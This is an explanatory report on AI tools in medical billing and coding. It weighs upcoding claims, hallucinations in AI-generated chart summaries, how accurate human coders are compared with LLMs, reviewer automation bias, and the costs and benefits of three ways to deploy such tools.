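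The AHA supports its case with a 5% rise in the case-mix index from 2019 to 2024, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is an average of DRG weights, which depend on the codes that hospitals bill. It would rise if patients were sicker or if hospitals coded the same patients more intensively. When the September analysis came out, the AHA told CNBC that it "lacks the context" needed to assess how the tools affect quality, access or spending.

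Billing companies blame the payment system. According to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, they maintain that their tools can correct years of under-documentation. Their own marketing supports the insurers on one point, which is that the tools raise revenue. Wennberg and colleagues collected these examples:

- SmarterDx, which sells chart review software, advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. Its case studies credit the software with $5.3 million a year in new revenue at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and $11.3 million a year at McLaren Health Care.
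- Arintra, an autonomous coding company, reports a 5.1% revenue increase at Mercyhealth.
- Ambience, which sells ambient scribes, reports a 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health.

These are vendors' figures about selected customers. They also measure revenue or complexity rather than accuracy, so a true diagnosis and a false one would both count as a success.

Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Hospitals earn more from each accepted diagnosis, and vendors promise them this revenue when selling their products. The Blue Cross companies pay the claims, and their analysts work for Blue Health Intelligence, a licensee of the association. Insurers can use findings of overcoding to justify paying less. They also use AI, and PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that UnitedHealth expects it to save nearly $1 billion in 2026, while the hospital chain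 HCA expects to save about $400 million. Insurers also have reasons to make patients look sick. The AHA cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

Nearly 70% of health plans in a PwC survey ranked hospitals' and doctors' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends inflating next year's costs, according to Olsen (2026), in *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*. Mehmet Oz, who heads the agency that runs Medicare, warned in September that AI would "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, though he expects long-term savings to make up for it, as reported by Hughes (2026), in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*. Neither the survey nor the forecast is an independent measurement, because both come from insurers.

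### When the invented detail is in the note

Auditors normally check a code against the patient's record, but this check becomes less reliable once AI also writes parts of the record. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai evaluated Epic IP Insights, a generative tool built into the electronic record that summarizes a patient's notes but does not assign codes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results.

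The headline figure of 12% is a share of statements, not of patients or summaries. The researchers built an AI program that split each summary into small separate statements, called "atomic content units", and flagged those it classified as hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven of the roughly 60 statements in an average summary. The percentage counts an invented disease and a minor wrong detail equally.

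Physicians checked the program's work on five other summaries and agreed with it on 96.95% of the 295 statements, disagreeing on nine. If the program made errors throughout at the rate they disagreed with it, the true share of hallucinations would be between about 9%, if all the errors were false alarms, and about 15%, if they were all misses. Five summaries are too few to establish the error rate.

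The tool also gave inconsistent results. When the researchers had it write a summary again, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. This doesn't by itself show that it missed anything important, because a summary may not need most of a long record, but Yesil Science treats it as ignoring the rest of the record. In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

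Suppose such a tool gives a new mother a diagnosis that nobody made. The error could reach the bill like this:

1. The tool reads a note about blood loss and a lower hemoglobin value, and writes "acute blood loss anemia" in its summary.
2. A tired doctor copies the summary into the discharge note and signs it.
3. Coding software finds the phrase, proposes D62, and cites the signed note as evidence.
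4. A coder compares the code with the cited sentence, sees that they match, and approves it.
5. The insurer asks for the record and receives the note with the doctor's signature.

Each check after the second step compares the code with a sentence that AI wrote. If other doctors copy that sentence into later notes, the record will seem to contain several independent confirmations of the same mistake. The Mount Sinai researchers did not trace any invented statements to a claim, so their study does not measure how often this happens. But a high rate of agreement between codes and notes is weak evidence of accuracy at a hospital where AI helps write both.

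### What an audit would have to show

A convincing audit would compare hospitals whose software and installation dates are known with similar hospitals that don't use the software. Reviewers would read random samples of stays from before and after the installation, without knowing each stay's hospital or period. They would need to read records both with and without the code, because only those without it can show how many real cases the hospital used to miss.

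Suppose a hospital had 1,000 births in the year before it installed the software and 1,000 in the year after, and that reviewers reached these results:

| Births | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Billed with D62 | 40 | 123 |
| Billed with D62, and the record supports it | 38 | 78 |
| Billed with D62, but the record does not support it | 2 | 45 |
| Record supports D62, but the hospital did not bill it | 42 | 2 |

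The insurer would see 83 more anemia diagnoses in its claims. The audit would show that 40 of them came from better recording of real cases and 43 from a rise in unsupported codes, so both sides would be partly right. An audit of only the second year's coded stays would find 45 unsupported codes but miss the 42 women whose anemia the hospital had previously left off the bill.

For each code, reviewers would need to check whether a doctor made the diagnosis, whether blood results or other original evidence agree with it, and whether the patient received any care because of it. If AI drafted the note, a signed copy isn't enough to answer these questions. Reviewers would also benefit from lab results, medication orders, earlier versions of the note and, if a scribe was used, the recording of the visit. Trilliant notes that insurers can use the details captured by scribes as evidence when auditing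 claims.

To find out whether AI caused the change, reviewers would also need the software's logs. These can show whether a doctor, a coder or a program first proposed each diagnosis, and whether anyone rejected it. Hospitals and their vendors hold those logs. An insurer can request the patient records behind a claim, but it would need the hospital's cooperation to trace a wrong code to the software.

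## Whether the remaining errors are acceptable

Soroush and colleagues wrote that overgeneral codes and fabricated specificity are "unacceptable for clinical use cases", but they did not say what error rate would be acceptable or give human coders the same test. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know both that rate and how human coders would score, because its own staff would otherwise do the coding, and they also make mistakes.

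### The case against use

The argument against using these models for billing has three premises:

1. The models make frequent errors.
2. The errors are hard to notice.
3. The errors cost more than the labor that the models save.

Soroush and colleagues provide evidence for the first two premises. GPT-4 got about two in three ICD-10-CM descriptions wrong, and 68.8% of its wrong answers were real, billable codes that would pass a check against a code table. The researchers did not weigh the cost of errors against the cost of labor, so the third premise needs other evidence.

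*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* also reaches a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It judges the models unsuitable in their base form, proposes fine-tuning, software tools and retrieval as remedies, and leaves open whether better systems could do the job. According to Mount Sinai, the researchers thought that combining models with expert knowledge could make billing more accurate and cheaper to administer, and they planned to develop such tools.

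### Recall from memory as the wrong test

Kwan, who works at the company AI Native Health, presented GPT-3.5's perfect score when given a search program as a challenge to the Mount Sinai conclusion. Norwood's *NEJM Study*, a commentary from a firm that sells coding services, agrees with the conclusion but calls the test "not how coders actually work", because the models saw only code descriptions and no patient documents. Human coders also look codes up, so it seems unfair to reject a model because it cannot recall them from memory.

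This answers the memory test well, but it is much weaker evidence that models code patient records well. Kwan acknowledges that a perfect score on 100 short descriptions raises questions about how varied and difficult they were. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* also notes that the benefit of retrieval depends on the task. On whole discharge summaries, only 45% of the diagnosis codes that GPT-5 proposed in one pass matched the hospital's bill.

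Retrieval also changes which errors are left. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* identifies two problems with using language models for coding: invented codes and valid codes used in the wrong context. Giving the model search results nearly eliminated the first problem but not the second. Retrieval therefore weakens the premise that errors are frequent but strengthens the premise that they are hard to notice, because a code table can't catch a valid code used in the wrong context.

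### How accurate human coders are

Human coding accuracy varies so much between studies that a single average is of little use. In *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026) cite a systematic review by Burns and colleagues that found a median accuracy of 83.2%, with a range from 50.5% to 97.8%, and describe this as a worldwide figure. But *Automated clinical coding*, a 2022 article, gives an average of about 83% and a range of 50% to 98% for the UK alone. These appear to be the same result, which probably describes only British hospitals.

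Azzeri and colleagues audited 445 records from a Malaysian teaching hospital. A medical officer and coding experts chose the correct principal diagnosis code for each record without seeing the original code. The hospital's four coders had chosen the same code in 340 records (76.4%). The coders were right about 81% of the time when the discharge summary stated a clear diagnosis, but only about 40% of the time when it did not. Coders with ten or more years of service did only slightly better than the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. Much of the error therefore came from what doctors wrote, which would also be a problem for a model reading the same summaries.

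Other checks of human coding give equally mixed results. The Scottish figures below come from *Automated clinical coding*. The Swedish and Norwegian figures come from official reviews cited in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025). The emergency department result comes from *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (2026).

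| Setting | What reviewers checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 2019–2020 | Main condition, first three characters | 92.5% |
| Scotland, 2019–2020 | Main condition, four characters | 88.8% |
| Swedish hospital cancer care | Main diagnosis | 78% |
| Norway, selected lung disease records from 2017 | Main diagnosis | As low as 60% |
| Emergency departments | Whether the code was fully accurate | 66.8% |

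In Scandinavia, junior doctors often do the coding and medical secretaries check it, which may partly explain the low figures there. The emergency department result covers only the 208 cases, out of about 300, on which all the reviewers agreed. Their disagreement about the rest shows that even experts with time to study a case often differ over its code.

### Coders, surgeons and GPT on the same operations

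*Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports*, the 2025 German meningioma study, allows a more direct comparison because people and two models coded the same 100 operations. One of the models was CodeMedic, a version of GPT customized for medical coding. The study uses two standards. "Sufficient" coding has the right codes for the procedure and the surgical approach, and no code for anything absent from the report. "Optimal" coding also includes every other code that could raise the hospital's revenue.

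| Who assigned the codes | Sufficient | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Professional coders | 100% | 94% |
| Surgeons | 99% | 69% |
| CodeMedic | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | Close to the surgeons |

The professional coders beat both models, but they were revising the surgeons' codes, while the models started from the operation report. The coders' score therefore measures the surgeon and the coder working together. The researchers also helped the models by telling them when the surgeons had used nerve monitoring, which operation reports at this hospital do not routinely record. Missing or inaccurate codes for this monitoring made up 84% of the surgeons' errors, so CodeMedic's lead over the surgeons in optimal coding may be due in large part to this help.

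The study also shows how well review worked on the surgeons' coding, which fell short of optimal in 31 cases before the coders revised it and in 6 afterward. The coders therefore fixed at least 25 of the 31, or 81%. Their task was easier because the surgeons kept making the same mistake and the patient's file contained the missing information. The models' errors were mostly wrong procedure codes, and the study did not test how many of those the coders would have caught.

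### Why these rates cannot be compared with F1

It is tempting to compare the Malaysian coders' 76% with GPT-5's F1 of 41%, but the two numbers measure different things. An audit of principal diagnoses asks about one code per record, while F1 covers the whole set. Suppose a patient has ten reference codes:

- A coder who reports only the principal diagnosis, and gets it right, scores 100% in the audit. The F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 10), or 18%.
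- A model that gets the nine secondary codes right and the principal diagnosis wrong scores 0% in the audit. Its F1 is 2 × 9 / (10 + 10), or 90%.

The answer keys also differ. Auditors decide what the code should have been, whereas most tests of models use the codes the hospital billed. The hospital's own coders would score 100% on those tests because their codes are the answer key.

The Taiwanese study *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (2021) did calculate F1 for people. Its eight coders, working without assistance, had a median F1 of 83%, and individual scores ranged from 65% to 98%. That median is about twice GPT-5's score, but the records and answer keys were different, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The direction of the gap is more believable because it agrees with the German comparison.

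### Whether people and models make the same errors

Human coding errors are often omissions. *Automated clinical coding* reports that Scottish coders under-coded about 20% of common conditions. In *Automated Billing Code Retrieval from MRI Scanner Log Data* (2019), technologists who entered billing codes for MRI scans by hand had lower recall (97.4%) than precision (98.8%) because they forgot codes more often than they added wrong ones. In the emergency department study, a third of the human-assigned codes were less than fully accurate, but only 4.3% gave an incorrect diagnosis.

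Models leave out codes, but in most of the tests on whole records they also added many that the patient's record did not support. They make some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Norwood relays a colleague's story about software that recorded heart attacks in patients from Michigan because their records contained "MI", which can stand for the state or for myocardial infarction. The story is secondhand and comes from an interested party, but the failure is plausible for a program that reads text without enough context.

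A hospital usually loses money when a comorbidity is forgotten, and the insurer usually overpays when one is invented. Two systems with the same F1 score can therefore lead to very different payments. Replacing human omissions with a model's false additions would raise payments even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

Models may also repeat an error more consistently than a group of coders would. A consistent error does more damage when nobody notices it, but it is also easier to fix. A hospital that finds its software adding a skull repair code to every brain operation can write one rule to stop it, which is faster than retraining every coder.

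### What a reviewer would leave behind

The most common reply to concerns about accuracy is that a coder will check the output. How much this helps depends on how many wrong codes the model proposes and how many of them the reviewer catches. Suppose that:

- the model proposes ten codes per record;
- 45% of them are right, as in the GPT-5 test;
- the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong ones and never deletes a right one.

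The number of wrong codes left in each record is then

10 × (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.90) = 0.55

or about one wrong code for every two records. If the errors are independent, about 43% of records would contain at least one. The result changes quickly with the catch rate.

| Wrong codes caught | Wrong codes left per record | Share of the final codes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.28 | 6% |
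| 90% | 0.55 | 11% |
| 75% | 1.38 | 23% |
| 45% | 3.03 | 40% |
| 20% | 4.40 | 49% |

Norwood says most organizations expect 95% accuracy from human coders. To reach that accuracy in the final codes from this starting point, the reviewer would have to catch about 96% of the wrong codes.

The 45% figure is probably too pessimistic, because Ghaffari and colleagues measured it against billed codes, and some of the unmatched codes may have correctly described the patient. If half of the unmatched codes were acceptable, a reviewer who catches 90% of wrong codes would leave one for every three or four records.

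The example is too optimistic in one respect, because it ignores missing codes. GPT-5 found only 41% of the billed codes in the same test. If 4.5 of its ten codes are right, the bill should contain about 11, and roughly six are missing. A reviewer who checks only the ten proposed codes will not find them. Finding them requires reading the record much as if there were no draft, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

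### How often reviewers accept wrong suggestions

The best evidence on how often reviewers catch errors comes from other areas of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from an AI program. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

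| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite contrary evidence. Experience reduced it but did not prevent it. The bottom two rows of the catch-rate table above roughly correspond to the least and most experienced radiologists.

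Other studies found smaller effects. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, which implies that they caught about 75% of the errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points, and that of students by 9.6. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more willing to disagree with it. A hospital could have its coders work the same way, but then the model would save little or no time.

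Unlike a radiologist reading a mammogram, a coder can search the record for the diagnosis and look up the rule, so the catch rate could be much higher. However, *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) reports that automation bias becomes more likely with heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure, and that no method reliably removes it. Coders often work under these conditions. In Scotland, a coder handles about 60 cases a day, or one every seven or eight minutes. A hospital that buys a model and then raises its coders' daily quota may lower the catch rate its safety argument depends on.

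### Experiments with coders

Researchers have tested coders with suggested codes in at least three studies, with mixed results for speed and accuracy.

In the Taiwanese study from 2021, suggestions raised the coders' median F1 from 83% to 92%. The suggestions came from an older kind of program whose F1 was only about 62% to 72%, according to Chomutare and colleagues. A tool can therefore be less accurate than the coders and still help them if it finds codes they would have missed and they reject most of its mistakes. But two of the eight coders did worse with the tool, including the one who scored highest without it. The coders also saved no time, taking a median of 5 minutes 43 seconds per case with suggestions and 5 minutes 39 seconds without.

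Chomutare and colleagues ran a randomized trial of Easy-ICD, a tool some of them had helped develop. Fifteen people from Norway and Sweden each coded ten long and ten short Swedish discharge summaries, using the tool for one set and not for the other. For each passage, the tool suggested five to seven codes, nearly all for digestive diseases.

| Notes | Median time without tool | Median time with tool | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool |
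|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 270 seconds | 122 seconds | 62% | 67% |
| Short | 102 seconds | 119 seconds | 60% | 70% |

The researchers estimate a 46% time saving on long notes and no significant difference on short ones. Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant.

The trial probably overstates the time saved on long notes. All the notes were in Swedish, and five of the six people who used the tool on the long ones were Swedish, while six of the nine who worked without it were Norwegian. The groups switched for the short notes, and the mostly Swedish group, now working without the tool, was faster. If the tool saves the same proportion of time on long and short notes, and one group was slower than the other by a constant factor, the four medians imply a saving of about 27%. This is a rough correction for a small trial, but it would explain why the tool seemed to work so well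 on long notes and not at all on short ones.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in a Taiwanese hospital's normal workflow. Ten certified coders coded 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks, alternating between manual work and three AI programs. All three programs significantly reduced the average coding time. The researchers write that the coders maintained their accuracy, but they analyze only time and satisfaction. Checking the programs' suggestions against the coders' final codes wouldn't establish accuracy either, because a wrong suggestion that a coder accepted would count as correct.

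Neither of these trials measured how often coders accepted wrong suggestions. Easy-ICD recorded whether participants accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, and those data could help answer the question, but Chomutare and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

### Weighing errors against labor

The labor a model would save can be cheap. The German researchers estimated that a senior doctor takes three minutes to code a meningioma operation, time worth €2.91. For a department with 1,800 operations a year, this adds up to €5,232.60, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to check the model's codes. By comparison, a single false anemia diagnosis can raise Medicare's payment for a pacemaker by $2,541.

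The third premise depends on how many more errors the hospital makes with the model than without it, so it is less obvious than these amounts make it look. Suppose a model saves five minutes of a coder's time per record, at $36 an hour, and reviewed records contain 0.55 wrong codes on average. The hospital then saves $3 per record in coder time.

| Wrong codes per record without the model | Extra wrong codes with the model | Average cost per extra error at which the savings disappear |
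|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | $10 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | $60 |
| 0.60 | None | No such point: the model saves labor and reduces errors |

So the premise can be true at a hospital with excellent coders and false at one with poor coders, even if both use the same model. The calculation is also incomplete because it treats all wrong codes as equally costly and ignores omitted codes.

The result also depends on whose costs count. A hospital that considers only its own budget could find a model worthwhile because undetected false diagnoses bring in money, at least until an audit or a lawsuit. For the payment system as a whole, the overpayment only moves money from payer to hospital, but the appeals, audits and damaged medical records add costs.

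### Three ways to use a model

People who favor AI in medical coding disagree about how much of the work the software should do, and few of them say what error rate they would accept.

**Suggestion.** The coder reads the record and uses the model's list as a reminder. Chomutare and colleagues, who have an interest in tools like their own, support this approach because they consider fully automatic coding nearly impossible with current methods, while suggestions leave the final decision to a person. *Automated clinical coding* also favors AI that supports coders, and points to backlogs that can last for months. A model with a high error rate can still be acceptable for this use, as the first Taiwanese study showed. The model's error rate matters less than whether the suggestions make coders more accurate and how long the coders take.

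In coding with review, the model drafts the codes and a coder approves them. The American Health Information Management Association, which represents the people who would do the reviewing, defines computer-assisted coding as the use of software that generates codes "for review, validation", as Chomutare and colleagues quote it. The American Hospital Association, whose members earn money from the codes, also calls human validation essential. Ghaffari and colleagues, who work for the insurer-owned company Optum, say their system is not meant to remove coder oversight.

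For this use, the number of errors left after review matters most. To measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, a hospital could add known wrong codes to a sample of drafts, then remove any that remain before billing. If reviewers caught only 75 of 100 such codes, the hospital would need a better model or more time for each review.

Companies such as CodaMetrix and Arintra sell software that can assign billing codes without human review, although a hospital can still have people check them. The software appeals to hospitals because it is fast, lowers labor costs and, according to vendors, raises revenue. Chomutare and colleagues describe an earlier automatic system, built on text-matching rules, that assigned 160,000 codes over 16 months. It worked 100 times faster than people, but its F1 score was only about 61%.

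Norwood, which sells coders' services, opposes replacing coders with AI, though it exempts dedicated coding software from its criticism of general models. Its 95% figure is the clearest standard any of these parties gives, but Norwood does not say whether it means 95% of codes or 95% of records. If each record has ten codes and errors are independent, a system that gets 95% of codes right would get every code right in only about 60% of records. To get 95% of records fully right, it would need to get about 99.5% of codes right.

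Without review, a model that got 95% of its codes right would leave 0.5 wrong codes per record, slightly fewer than the 0.55 left when a reviewer catches nine in ten errors from a model that gets 45% right. A model could therefore do without review in principle, but it would have to be far more accurate. GPT-5 came closest in the later German study, where it coded 86 of 100 meningioma reports fully correctly when given detailed rules. Professional coders had reached 94 of 100 under somewhat looser criteria.

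A hospital could limit unreviewed coding to one narrow kind of visit and have experts audit a random sample, with errors that change the payment counted separately. The sample would have to be large, because if the auditors found 5 wrong codes among 100, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With 50 wrong codes among 1,000, the range would narrow to about 4% to 6.5%.
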